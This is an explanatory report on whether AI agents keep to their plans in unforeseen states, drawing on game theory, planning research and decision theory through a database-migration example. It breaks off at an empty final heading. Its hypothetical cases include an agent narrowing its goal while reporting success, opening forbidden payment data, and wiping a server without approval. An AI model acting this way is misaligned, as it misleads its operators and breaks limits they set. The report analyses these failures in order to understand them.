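# Do AI agents keep to their plans when they reach states they did not expect?

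## What is an agent's plan, and when is a state unexpected?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. In many current agents, a language model (a neural network that produces text) writes commands, and the surrounding software executes them. Such an agent often writes a plan before a long task, and its supervisors tend to read the plan as a forecast of its behaviour. The forecast depends on assumptions about the world, and when one of them is wrong, the agent has to act without an instruction that fits. It may adjust its next steps and carry on, lose track of its goal, or break a rule it had kept until then.

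Researchers in robotics and game theory worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution* (2019), from the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), separates two questions that arise after a surprise: how the system should revise its picture of the world, and what it should do now. The terms needed to discuss both are easiest to introduce with an example.

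### A database migration

An operator asks an agent to move a company's customer database from an old server to a new one, and hands it an inventory of the tables in the database. The goal is to have all the customer data on the new server. There are two rules: the agent must not delete anything without approval, and it must not open tables of payment data. The agent writes a plan in five steps:

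1. Back up the old database.
2. Create an empty copy of every table in the inventory on the new server.
3. Copy the records across, table by table.
4. Compare the record counts on the two servers.
5. Switch the company's applications to the new server and shut the old one down.

At step three the agent lists the tables on the old server and finds one, holding customers' loyalty points, that the inventory omits.

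The agent's *history* at this moment is everything it has observed and done so far: the request, the inventory, the backup, the empty tables and the puzzling listing. Its *plan* is the sequence of five steps it fixed in advance for the situations it expected. A *contingent plan* has branches for named events, for example "if the backup fails, retry twice and then ask the operator". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, expected or not. The *trajectory* is the full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one run, so it exists only once the run is over.

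Game theorists use "strategy" for what this report calls a policy. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) gives the word two readings: a complete description of how a player behaves given each piece of information, or the contingent plan that the player has in mind. The two are the same for a player who would always carry out the plan, but a language-model agent might not. Its plan is text that the model wrote, while its policy is whatever the network and its software would do at each history, which no one has written down.

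An agent cannot depart from its policy, because whatever it does on finding the extra table is, by definition, what the policy gives for that history. Whether an agent "stayed consistent" must therefore be judged against the stated steps, the goal or the rules.

### What a plan leaves open

A simple example is an agent that makes three decisions. Each time it either proceeds or stops to ask, and after each step it observes either that everything is normal or that something is odd. A fixed plan is a list of three actions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 fixed plans. A policy specifies an action for every point where the agent might have to decide. There is one such point at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. With two possible actions at each of these seven points, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. The 8 fixed plans are the only policies in which the agent's actions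 don't depend on what it observes.

One run visits three of the seven points. It doesn't show what the agent would do at the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 policies would have produced exactly that run. Suppose that both observations were normal and the agent proceeded three times. One of the 16 policies would also have proceeded at the four unvisited points, whatever it observed, and another would have stopped to ask at all four, so an observer of this run cannot tell whether the agent is reckless or careful.

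More runs under ordinary conditions give limited help, because they keep passing through the same decision points. If each observation has a one in a hundred chance of being odd, independently of the others, then about twenty of a thousand runs will include an odd observation before the agent's last decision, and most likely none will include two in a row. The number of possible policies also grows quickly with the length of the task. With five decisions, there are 32 fixed plans, 31 decision points and about 2.1 billion policies, of which about 67 million are consistent with any single run.

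So watching an agent in expected situations does not settle what it would do in others. This is a point of logic, and a limited one. It does not imply that agents behave erratically once something odd happens. Nobody draws real policies at random from the 128, and an agent that asks about one odd observation will probably ask about another. But that "probably" rests on an assumption about how the agent came by its policy, and the run itself does not supply the assumption. (For a language model the policy usually gives probabilities instead of a single action, so a single visit does not fully settle even the three visited points.)

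### Points that a strategy rules out

The figure of seven is based only on the agent's observations, but a history also contains the agent's own actions. With the actions included, every decision has four possible sequels, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and 2²¹, about 2.1 million, policies. The number of policies follows from the general formula in *Sequential Games*, which multiplies together the numbers of actions available at all the histories.

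But an agent that follows a given policy can reach only 7 of the 21 points, because the other 14 come after an action the policy does not choose. For instance, a policy that proceeds at the start still specifies what to do after stopping to ask at the start. Policies that differ only in such entries behave identically in every environment, as long as the agent makes no slips. The textbook's term for them is "behaviorally equivalent". Each group of equivalent policies contains 2¹⁴ policies, so the number of groups is 2²¹ / 2¹⁴, which equals the earlier count of 128.

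Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional reading of "strategy" does not fit the way game theorists use the term. The difficulty, according to lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, is that the definition requires a player to specify actions after histories that are impossible if the player carries out the plan. In an example from *Sequential Games*, a referee puts a dollar on the table. The first player either takes it, which ends the game, or leaves it, in which case the referee adds another dollar and the second player faces the same choice. The players keep alternating in this way up to four dollars. "Take the first dollar, and take the three dollars if the game gets that far" and "take the first dollar, but leave the three" count as different strategies, although a player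 who follows either will never see three dollars on the table.

Osborne and Rubinstein interpret the extra entries as other players' beliefs about what this player would do after failing to follow the plan. Rubinstein treats an equilibrium strategy as a plan of action together with the considerations that make it optimal. In the dollar game, for example, whether to take the first dollar depends on what the second player would do with two, which depends on what the second player expects the first to do with three. The entry for three dollars therefore helps justify the first move, even though the first player never acts on it.

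Reading the entries as beliefs has a problem, which Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate with a chain store that faces a new challenger in each of many cities. In the standard solution, the store cooperates with every challenger that enters, however it treated earlier ones. A challenger who has just watched the store fight many entrants in a row must therefore still expect cooperation, though according to the notes, expecting another fight seems more reasonable. The same problem arises with an agent that has already departed from its plan. The departure is evidence about the agent, and predicting its next action from the plan alone ignores that evidence.

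A more radical answer is to drop the plan's entries for points that the predicted play never reaches. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) contains a game in which two respectable styles of reasoning both predict that the first player will end the game at once, but disagree about what the second player would have done otherwise. The article argues that a theory of rational play can leave the second player's choice unspecified, because the predicted play is the same either way. That seems defensible for a theory that describes how rational players actually play, but it is little use to someone about to give an agent access to a production database. Over many runs, the environment and the agent's own mistakes will lead it to some of the points the plan omits, and the operator needs to know what the agent will do there.

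### Universal plans and their size

One way to avoid gaps in a plan is to write down a whole policy, which gives an action for every state. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposes doing this automatically. A classical planner takes one initial state and one final state and returns a course of action between them. Schoppers gave the planner only a goal condition, so it could not assume a particular course of events and had to produce a suitable reaction for each anticipated situation. Which parts of this "universal plan" the robot executes depends on how the environment behaves. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about and knocks them down.

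The best-known objection to universal plans is their size. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to primitive actions, which the agent can execute immediately, so "stop and think" does not count. If the agent has n independent on-off sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. With a single yes-or-no action to decide on, each situation allows two answers, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans, which is 256 for three sensors and a 309-digit number for ten. Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that might encode such a plan. Each two-input gate is one of 16 types, and each wire can come from any sensor or any other gate, which limits the number of distinct circuits with g gates. There are far fewer small circuits than universal plans, so a typical plan needs a number of gates that grows exponentially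 with n. For a single action, his formula gives at least about 60 gates for ten sensors, 31,000 for twenty and 20 million for thirty. Present hardware can easily hold 20 million gates, but each further ten sensors multiplies the number by several hundred.

The argument depends heavily on the word "typical". Most functions have no pattern that a small circuit could exploit, but the functions that matter in practice may well have one. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, by Jonsson and Backstrom, reports that Schoppers based his defence on this point, arguing that planning problems have structure and that structure permits compact plans. Ginsberg had doubts even about simple cases. His test problem was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a domain with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply, describes a system called Blockhead that solves this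 problem efficiently, so a large number of situations does not by itself make a task infeasible for a reactive system. Ginsberg's other example is more convincing. Someone stacking blocks near a baby who keeps moving them might carry both blocks at once, change the order, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is, and it seems unlikely that a designer would have tabulated all that.

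Jonsson and Backstrom later replaced the averaging argument with a proof about the worst case. They proved that universal plans cannot meet three requirements at once for every planning problem, unless a conjecture that complexity theorists widely accept is false. The plan's size and running time must each stay within a fixed power of the problem's size, and the plan must reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Dropping any one requirement makes the other two achievable. Without the limit on size, the plan can be a huge table in which the agent quickly looks up its current state. Without the limit on time, it can be a small program that covers every state by planning afresh from the current state at every step and executing the first action.

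A trained neural network is a compact policy, and a fast one if it answers without extended reasoning. The proof allows such a network to do well on the problems that actually come up, but it rules out a small, fast network that is right everywhere in hard domains. In those domains, the network will therefore choose poor actions for some histories, and its developers do not have a list of those histories.

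There is therefore a trade-off between specifying a plan and specifying a policy. Because the plan is short, an operator can read its five migration steps in a few seconds, object to one of them and later check whether the agent carried them out, but the steps don't mention loyalty points. A policy covers loyalty points and everything else, but nobody can review it entry by entry. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that the concept of strategy already captures the plans of ideal agents, and that plans matter in their own right for agents with limited powers of reasoning, for whom constructing the decision problem is as important as finding the best move in it. Language-model agents plainly have limited powers of reasoning.

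A practical system can take a middle position, letting the steps of a plan vary while keeping its obligations fixed. In the ICAPS proceedings, Agrawal and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describe a scheduler for the Mars 2020 rover that recomputes its schedule several times during execution because activities end earlier or later than predicted. Some activities have alternative versions, such as a small, medium or large mosaic of images that takes 100, 200 or 400 seconds. The scheduler must include exactly one version and should prefer the largest, but never at the expense of a mandatory activity.

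Ginsberg accepted preparing for likely events, and even for what he called "vaguely likely" ones. He concluded that an agent must either replan when something sufficiently unexpected happens or stay within the limits that its designers set when they built the table. He also noted that the compromise of storing a table in which some entries read "call the planner" fails for situations no one has thought of, because someone has to mark those entries in advance.

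### Four ways for a state to be unexpected

The catch matters more for some surprises than for others, and the general term "unexpected state" covers four different things.

A state can be *unlikely but foreseen*. Suppose the connection drops while an agent is copying records. The agent knew this could happen, gave it a small probability, and either included a branch for it in its plan or decided not to. The event is consistent with the agent's model of the world. *Sequential Games* states that a player who receives information that had positive probability updates by the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

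An agent's own mistake can put it in an *off-path* state. Suppose the agent created the empty tables on a test server by mistake and notices this at step three. It would not have reached this state if it had carried out the plan and the world had behaved as assumed. The plan is based on the agent executing it correctly, so this state has probability zero under the plan, and conditional probability is undefined given an event of probability zero. The textbook's players form "brand new" beliefs at such a point. The agent would do well to include new beliefs about itself, since whatever caused this mistake may have caused others, and its notes on steps one and two may also be wrong.

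The loyalty-points table is *unforeseen*. While planning, the agent never considered that the inventory might be incomplete, so it assigned that possibility no probability, not even zero. Assigning zero would have meant considering the possibility and dismissing it. Discovering the table enlarges the set of possibilities the agent reasons about, a change philosophers discuss as awareness growth. Whether a possibility counts as unforeseen is less clear for language models, because a model that overlooked incomplete inventories while planning could probably explain the problem at length if asked. The practical test is whether the possibility came up when the agent made the plan, and the trajectory offers at least some evidence about that.

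Finally, a state can be *untrained*, meaning that nothing in the agent's training resembled it. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. It concerns the agent's policy rather than its plan. For example, the old server might run a database product so rare that the model never worked with it in training.

These categories overlap, since a plan can foresee a state that the model never met in training. Suppose the operator adds a branch to the five steps: if you find a table that the inventory omits, lock it with the company's in-house tool and file a report. The extra table is now a foreseen event. But if the model never had to break off a copying job and use an unfamiliar tool during training, its behaviour at that history depends on how well its training generalises. It may follow the branch, or it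 may go on copying, as it did in every similar job it practised. Conversely, a model that met hundreds of faulty inventories in training may handle the loyalty points well even though its plan has no branch for them. A thorough plan is therefore weak evidence about the policy, and a gap in the plan is not enough reason to expect trouble.

### Steps, goal and rules

After any kind of surprise, an agent can change its remaining steps, change its goal or break a rule. Suppose the agent adds the loyalty-points table to its list, creates an empty copy on the new server and continues. It has changed its steps but kept its goal and followed the rules. This is replanning, and here it is what the operator would want. Suppose instead that the agent decides its job was only to move the tables in the inventory, and reports success at the end. It has kept all five steps, but its goal has shrunk from "all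 the customer data" to "all the listed data". Or suppose the agent cannot tell what the table contains, opens it to find out, and discovers card numbers. It was still pursuing its goal, but it broke a rule.

Counting departures from the stated steps would rank these cases badly, giving a perfect score to the agent whose goal shrank and a lower score to the one that replanned sensibly. Following the steps is evidence of consistency only while the assumptions behind them hold, and those assumptions often stop holding when the agent reaches an unexpected state.

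The three can be hard to tell apart. If the request had read "move the tables in the inventory", ignoring the loyalty points would fit the goal as worded, but only the operator could say whether it fit the intention. Small changes can also add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) starts from the observation that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even when each choice seems well suited to them. This problem explains the interest in dynamic consistency, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later point it reaches.

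A change of goal or rules also doesn't always count against the agent. Suppose it stops at step three and asks, and the operator replies that the company ended the loyalty scheme years ago and the table can stay behind. The agent then completes its five steps without the table. It takes the same actions on the two servers as the agent that quietly shrank its goal. The trajectories differ only in one question and one answer, but because of that exchange, the narrower goal is the operator's decision.

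## When does a rational agent keep to its plan?

If an agent maximises expected utility, keeps the same preferences and updates its probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule, the policy it judges best at the start remains best at every later point it had some chance of reaching. This is the central result on dynamic consistency. It applies to policies, which include a response to each observation, but not to fixed lists of steps. An agent that drops step four because of what it saw at step three may still be following its best policy.

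### Why the best policy stays best

To find the expected utility of a policy, multiply the utility of each complete history by the probability that the policy leads to it, and add up the products. The same sum can be grouped by what the agent might observe along the way. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, writes the grouped version as

Σᵢ P(eᵢ) u(cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(Aⱼ) × [ Σ P(eᵢ | Aⱼ) u(cᵢ) ]

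Each eᵢ is a full description of how the world might be, cᵢ is the outcome the policy produces in that case, and each Aⱼ is a possible observation. The sum in brackets, taken over the cases compatible with Aⱼ, is the value the agent would calculate for the rest of its policy after observing Aⱼ and updating. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, identifies dynamic consistency with this equation, which probability theorists call the law of iterated expectation.

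Suppose that after some observation the agent could do better than its policy prescribes. Replacing the policy's instructions for that observation with better ones, and changing nothing else, would raise the agent's expected utility after that observation and leave it the same after every other. If the observation had positive probability, the policy's overall expected utility would rise too, so the original policy was not the best one at the start.

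Suppose the agent in the database migration estimates a one in ten chance that the connection will drop. A run without a drop is worth 100. After a drop, the agent can restart the copying, for a result worth 40, or resume from the last finished table, for a result worth 70. Planning to restart has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and planning to resume has an expected value of 97. Resuming is better by 30 points after a drop, which adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 points to the plan's expected value at the start. An agent that compares whole policies therefore plans to resume from the start, and has no reason to change its mind when the connection drops.

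The argument assumes that the agent values outcomes the same way before and after the observation, that thinking takes no time or other resources, and that the agent remembers what it has seen and done, which game theorists call perfect recall. Finally, changing what the agent would do after one observation must not change the probability of that observation or what happens if the agent observes something else. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) ensures this by having nature choose the state of the world once, before the agent's first action.

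The toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Gregory Kavka, breaks this last condition. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm, and you may keep the money whether or not you drink. Once the money has arrived, not drinking is plainly better. But if you know that you won't drink, you presumably can't form the intention, and then there is no money. Changing the instruction for the afternoon changes the probability of the morning's payment, so the best policy at the start can include a step that is not best when its time comes. (Such cases are one motive for "updateless" agents, which go on following the policy they judged best at the start.)

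When the conditions hold, the agent also needs much less computation to plan. It can find the best action at each of the last decisions and work backwards to the first, without comparing whole policies. This is called dynamic programming, or "folding back" a decision tree. Giang notes that it depends on the law of iterated expectation, as does dividing a large planning problem into smaller ones.

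### Histories of probability zero

If the connection drops only once in a thousand runs, planning to restart lowers expected utility at the start by just 0.03 points. If the agent gives the drop zero probability, planning to restart doesn't lower expected utility at all, so both policies have an expected utility of 100 and both are optimal. A policy that is optimal at the start can contain any instruction for a history of probability zero. Halpern and Leung accordingly describe dynamic consistency as covering only those future points that the agent reaches "with positive probability".

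Real agents are at best nearly optimal, and for them the guarantee weakens as observations become less likely, well before the probability reaches zero. If a policy falls short of the best by δ at the start, the argument guarantees only that it falls short by no more than δ/p after an observation of probability p. An initial shortfall of 0.1 points therefore allows a loss of 1 point after a one-in-ten event and 100 points, the whole value of the job in the migration example, after a one-in-a-thousand event.

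The agent's own mistakes, such as creating the empty tables on a test server, also have probability zero under its plan. A policy that would respond to that mistake by wiping the test server without approval therefore has the same expected score at the start as one that would stop and ask.

Game theorists have proposed several ways to constrain behaviour at such points, the simplest of which is subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the players know everything that has happened so far. Subgame perfection requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others' in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the dollar game described earlier, this excludes "take the first dollar, but leave the three", because if a player left three dollars, the other player would take four. The requirement assumes that everyone will choose rationally from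 any point onward, even after a move that no rational player would have made.

Subgame perfection adds no requirement at a point where a player can't tell which history has occurred. Suppose the plan has a second agent make the backup, but the migration agent finds nothing in the agreed place. The second agent may have skipped the job or saved the files elsewhere. Both possibilities had probability zero under the plan, and no subgame starts at that point because the migration agent can't tell them apart.

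In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) acknowledged that his earlier definition of a "perfect" equilibrium left difficulties of this sort. He renamed the earlier concept "subgame perfect" and introduced a stricter one, now known as trembling-hand perfection. It uses modified versions of the game in which each player, at every decision, takes every available action with at least some tiny probability, as if a hand might slip. Every history then has positive probability, so the ordinary argument applies everywhere. A combination of strategies is perfect if equilibria of these modified games approach it as the probability of a slip goes to zero. Selten showed that every finite game in which players have perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium.

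His construction treats each of a player's decision points as if a separate agent controlled it, so a slip at one point is not evidence about slips at another. That assumption is doubtful for software agents, because one wrong entry in an agent's notes can cause the same slip repeatedly.

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about how the game has gone so far. The economist Milchtaich explains that where Bayes' rule gives no answer, theorists specify these beliefs as part of the solution, alongside the strategies. But they must be a limit of beliefs that Bayes' rule does supply when players take every action with some positive probability.

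Kreps and Wilson's condition allows different beliefs about why the backup is missing. Suppose the second agent skips the job with probability ε and misplaces the files with probability 3ε. Given that the backup is missing, Bayes' rule makes misplaced files three times as likely as a skipped job, however small ε is, so the limiting probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. If the probability of misplacing the files is instead ε², then as ε approaches zero the agent becomes certain that nobody made a backup. The first belief is a reason to search for the files, and the second is a reason to make a new backup at once. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, also found that, contrary to a claim by Kreps and Wilson, beliefs can meet the condition even when no single combination of strategies would produce them by Bayes' rule.

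An agent that reasons in any of these ways will at least have a considered response to its own and others' mistakes. That response depends on which mistakes the agent thinks are likely, and a log of past failures is a better guide to their likelihood than the definition of an equilibrium.

### Plans that fail without a surprise

An agent can also abandon its plan when everything happens as expected. Suppose it can have 60 units at time 1 or 100 units at time 2, and it values any future payoff at half its amount, however far off. At time 0 it values the 60 at 30 and the 100 at 50, so it plans to wait for the 100. At time 1 it can have the 60 immediately and values it in full, but it still values the 100 at 50, so it takes the 60.

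The classic analysis of such reversals is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz set aside risk and uncertainty and found that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not keep to it, even if all their expectations about the future prove correct.

Impatience alone does not make an agent reverse its plan. An agent that halves a payoff's value for each period of delay values the 60 at 30 and the 100 at 25 at time 0, so it plans to take the 60, and at time 1 it does. Strotz proved that when the discount depends on the delay, a constant discount rate is the only kind that rules out reversals. With a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause reversals either. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it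 is their birthday need not give that date more weight as it approaches.

The agent that took the 60 violated the assumption of fixed preferences, because it ranked the same two histories differently at time 0 and time 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount in a way that causes these reversals.

Reversals can also come from the decision rule. Minimax regret is a rule for agents that have no probabilities to work with. The regret of an option in a given state of the world is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Halpern and Leung apply it to a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. The following payoffs satisfy the conditions they set:

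| | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 25 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 |
| Play both days | 5 | 20 |

On the first day, the largest regrets are 20 for studying both days, 15 for playing and then studying, and 20 for playing both days. The student therefore plays, and intends to study the next day. By the second day she has learned nothing new about the exam, but she can no longer study both days. If she compares only the two plans that are left, studying has a largest regret of 10 (if the exam is easy, she could have played) and playing has a largest regret of 5, so she plays again.

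The reversal disappears if she keeps the lost option in the comparison, because the regrets are then 15 and 20, as on the first day. Halpern and Leung prove that this prevents reversals whenever the agent gains no new information. If the student learns overnight whether the exam will be hard, she must still include lost options to rule out reversals in general, but her beliefs must also meet further conditions. Halpern and Leung also discuss Epstein and Le Breton's theorem that, under a few axioms, only agents with Bayesian beliefs can be dynamically consistent. The theorem does not rule out dynamically consistent regret minimisers, because they violate one of the axioms.

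### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that does not foresee its own reversals chooses *naively*. At time 0 it plans to wait for the 100, but at time 1 it takes the 60. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do at time 1, so it treats waiting as unavailable and plans to take the 60. Both agents take the 60, but an operator who reads their plans would correctly predict only the sophisticated agent's choice.

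The two agents act differently if they have a third option at time 0, such as taking 35 units immediately. The sophisticated agent accepts the 35, but the naive agent refuses because it expects to wait for the 100, which it values at 50. The naive agent ends up with the 60, which it valued at only 30 at time 0.

Strotz called the sophisticated approach "consistent planning" and described another remedy, precommitment, in which people restrict their own later options. At time 0 the sophisticated agent would give up almost 20 units to lock itself into waiting, since waiting is worth 50 and its realistic alternative without the 35 is worth 30. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought people don't precommit more often because they don't know what they will want or what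 opportunities they will have, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open. An agent locked into five migration steps would have the same problem, because it could not add the loyalty-points table when it found it.

A *resolute* agent plans to wait and then waits, even though no lock forces it to. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this as rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even if that way sometimes selects an act that doesn't serve them best. In the toxin puzzle, a resolute person drinks the toxin and ends up a million dollars richer than someone who always picks the best act of the moment.

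Resoluteness is most useful when the agent's present and future selves both gain from it. When the 35 units are available, an agent that expects to abandon its plan takes them at once and gets nothing at time 1. If it can rely on itself to wait, it refuses them and has a prospect worth 50 at time 1, so it is better off at both times. Without the 35 units, resoluteness benefits the agent's self at time 0 but leaves its self at time 1 with 50 instead of 60, and it's harder to see why the later self should agree.

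Even with the 35 units, it is unclear why the agent should act against its present preference at time 1. It has already refused those units, so it can take the 60 without losing anything it still cares about. Strotz thought it was not rational to keep obeying a plan merely because it was optimal at an earlier date. Jaffray questions whether anyone could actually keep to such a plan. If the agent's successive selves are players in a game, sophisticated choice is the subgame perfect equilibrium, which makes it credible, unlike a promise to wait.

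He replies that these players are unusual because they share many of their interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, points to how the agent will view its choice once the plan is complete. Someone who keeps spending their retirement savings will regret it, and that is a reason to keep to the savings plan now. This argument supports waiting for the 100 better than it supports drinking the toxin, because drinking it brings no extra money and causes a stomach ache the person will regret. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that an agent in this position may be under rational pressure to change its present preference, so that it can keep to the plan without acting against that preference.

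Jaffray's feasibility problem mostly disappears when a program's designer fixes its later choices, but the objection about rationality remains. The better argument for resoluteness is that repeatedly giving way leaves an agent worse off, but that is no reason to ignore new information. Bratman himself recommends keeping to a plan only as long as there is no problem with it.

### Computing a resolute plan

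Jaffray wanted a procedure that a computer could run, and his main example involves ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. An agent with this aversion might give red a weight of 1/3 and black and yellow a weight of only 0.2 each.

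The agent can go down or up. Going down pays 1 unit for certain, plus 100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the chance of winning the 100 exactly 1/3 whatever the unknown mix of black and yellow balls, so the agent values this option at 34.3. If the agent goes up, it sees the coin before choosing between two options. One pays 100 if the ball is red. The other pays 2 units for certain, plus 100 if the ball is black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

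The plan to go up and then bet on black or yellow pays one unit more than going down in every outcome. At the start, the agent values this plan at 35.3. But once the coin has landed, the odds are unknown again. The agent then values the bet on black at 22 and the bet on red at 33.3, so it would choose red. A sophisticated agent foresees this, compares 33.3 with the 34.3 it assigns to going down, and goes down. It has picked a *dominated* plan, one that pays less than another available plan whatever happens.

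A resolute agent goes up and bets on black or yellow, but dynamic programming will not find this plan because it chooses the best action at each point based only on what can still happen afterwards. Jaffray changes the example so that black is the alternative to red after tails as well as after heads, and going down pays nothing. The best plan at the start is now to go up and bet on red either way. The agent faces the same choice after heads as before, but a resolute agent should now bet on red instead of black. No method that considers only what can happen after that point can give both answers.

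One could instead compare every complete policy at the start and follow the best one, but the number of policies soon makes this impractical. Jaffray's alternative assigns a positive weight to every possible event, treats the weights as probabilities, and uses dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest average payoff. That policy cannot be dominated, because a policy that did better in every case would have a higher average. The method repeats this with other sets of weights and collects the resulting policies.

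In the mildest version, the agent promises only to avoid actions that appear in none of the collected policies, and otherwise chooses in the sophisticated way. This protects it from "money pumps", in which it pays a fee to return to an earlier position, and from paying to avoid information. Jaffray shows with a second example that the agent can still end up with a dominated plan by combining the beginning of one good policy with the end of another. To prevent this, a stricter version works backwards through the decisions but keeps each collected policy's continuation intact, and uses the agent's real preferences only to choose among these continuations. The final plan is then never dominated.

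Jaffray doubted that every later self would accept whatever sacrifice this requires, so he also allowed each self to reject a continuation that is worse than the best one it could enforce by more than a fixed tolerance. In the urn example, betting on black after heads means giving up 33.3 − 22 = 11.3 units of value, so the resolute plan is acceptable with a tolerance of 12 but not with a tolerance of 10. In some problems no plan is acceptable to every self, and the procedure fails. All the versions also need a complete list of possible events at the start, so they don't help with an event that nobody thought to list.

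## What should happen to a commitment when an unforeseen possibility appears?

The results on dynamic consistency assume that the agent could list every possibility when it chose its policy. The migration agent could not, because the idea of an incomplete inventory never came up while it was planning. Once the idea does come up, Bayes' rule cannot tell the agent what to believe. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

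P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the agent gave a hypothesis H a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero after any evidence that had positive probability. If the agent never conceived of H, there is no P(H) to put into the formula. Ordinary learning moves probability among possibilities the agent already had. Awareness growth adds a possibility, so the agent has to take probability away from the old ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take or from which.

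### Making room for a new possibility

A popular answer is "reverse Bayesianism", which Karni and Vierø developed. As Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) summarise it in *Open-minded updatelessness*, if A and B are incompatible and the agent was already aware of both, the ratio P(A)/P(B) should stay the same when its awareness grows. Suppose the copying job is slow, and the agent gives a 60% probability to a faulty network and 40% to an overloaded disk. It then realises that a security scanner might be slowing the transfer. If it gives the scanner 50%, it must cut the other two to 30% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine what probability the agent should give the scanner.

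Mahtani (2021) and Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general norm, because becoming aware of something can be evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose that, instead of a scanner, the agent thinks of another team running reports on the old server. It has observed nothing new, but reports would overload the disk and not the network, so it has found another way for its second explanation to be true. That explanation should become more likely relative to the first, which reverse Bayesianism does not allow. Reverse Bayesianism still looks like a sensible default when the new possibility is unrelated to the old ones, though deciding whether it is unrelated takes judgement.

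The agent could instead use a procedure that assigns probabilities to any list of possibilities, and rerun it whenever the list grows. It might give every possibility an equal probability, or favour simple ones. Macé and colleagues find this approach attractive but expect it to need too much computation in many cases, and they leave the choice of procedure open.

### Keeping or reopening a commitment

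Their main concern is an agent that has already committed itself. An *updateless* agent, much like a resolute one, keeps to the policy that was best by its prior, the probabilities it started with. This can be an advantage against opponents who predict the agent's behaviour. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Such advantages push agents to commit early, when they have had little time to think and have probably overlooked something. Macé and colleagues worry that early advanced AI systems might make catastrophic commitments this way.

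A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its policy. This is dynamically consistent, but the agent is stuck with whatever errors its ignorance caused. It may also have no instructions for its new situation, for example if it discovers a rule that makes a planned action impossible.

When an *open-minded* updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that is best according to that prior, considering only policies consistent with what it has already done. It still doesn't update on its observations in the ordinary way, so an observation can make it aware of a possibility without counting as evidence for that possibility.

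In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it knows what Alice would do in response to either move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares (drives straight on), −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. Once the predictor has dared, swerving is better for her. But if she would swerve at that point, the predictor knows it and dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

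Now suppose there is a prior probability p that the predictor is "crazy", meaning it dares no matter what Alice's policy is. Always daring gets Alice 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so its expected utility is −10p. Swerving when dared gets her −1 against either, so it is better when −1 > −10p, or p > 1/10. If p is 5%, always daring is worth −0.5 and she should commit to it, but if p is 20%, it is worth −2 and she should not.

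The difficulty arises if Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She thinks always daring is worth 0, so she commits to it. Then the predictor dares, which was impossible in her model of the game, and she realizes that the predictor may be crazy. (The example ignores the possibility that she misperceived the move.) A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice asks what p should have been at the start. If she considers the two types of predictor equally likely, p is 1/2 and always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

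### How an opponent can exploit an open mind

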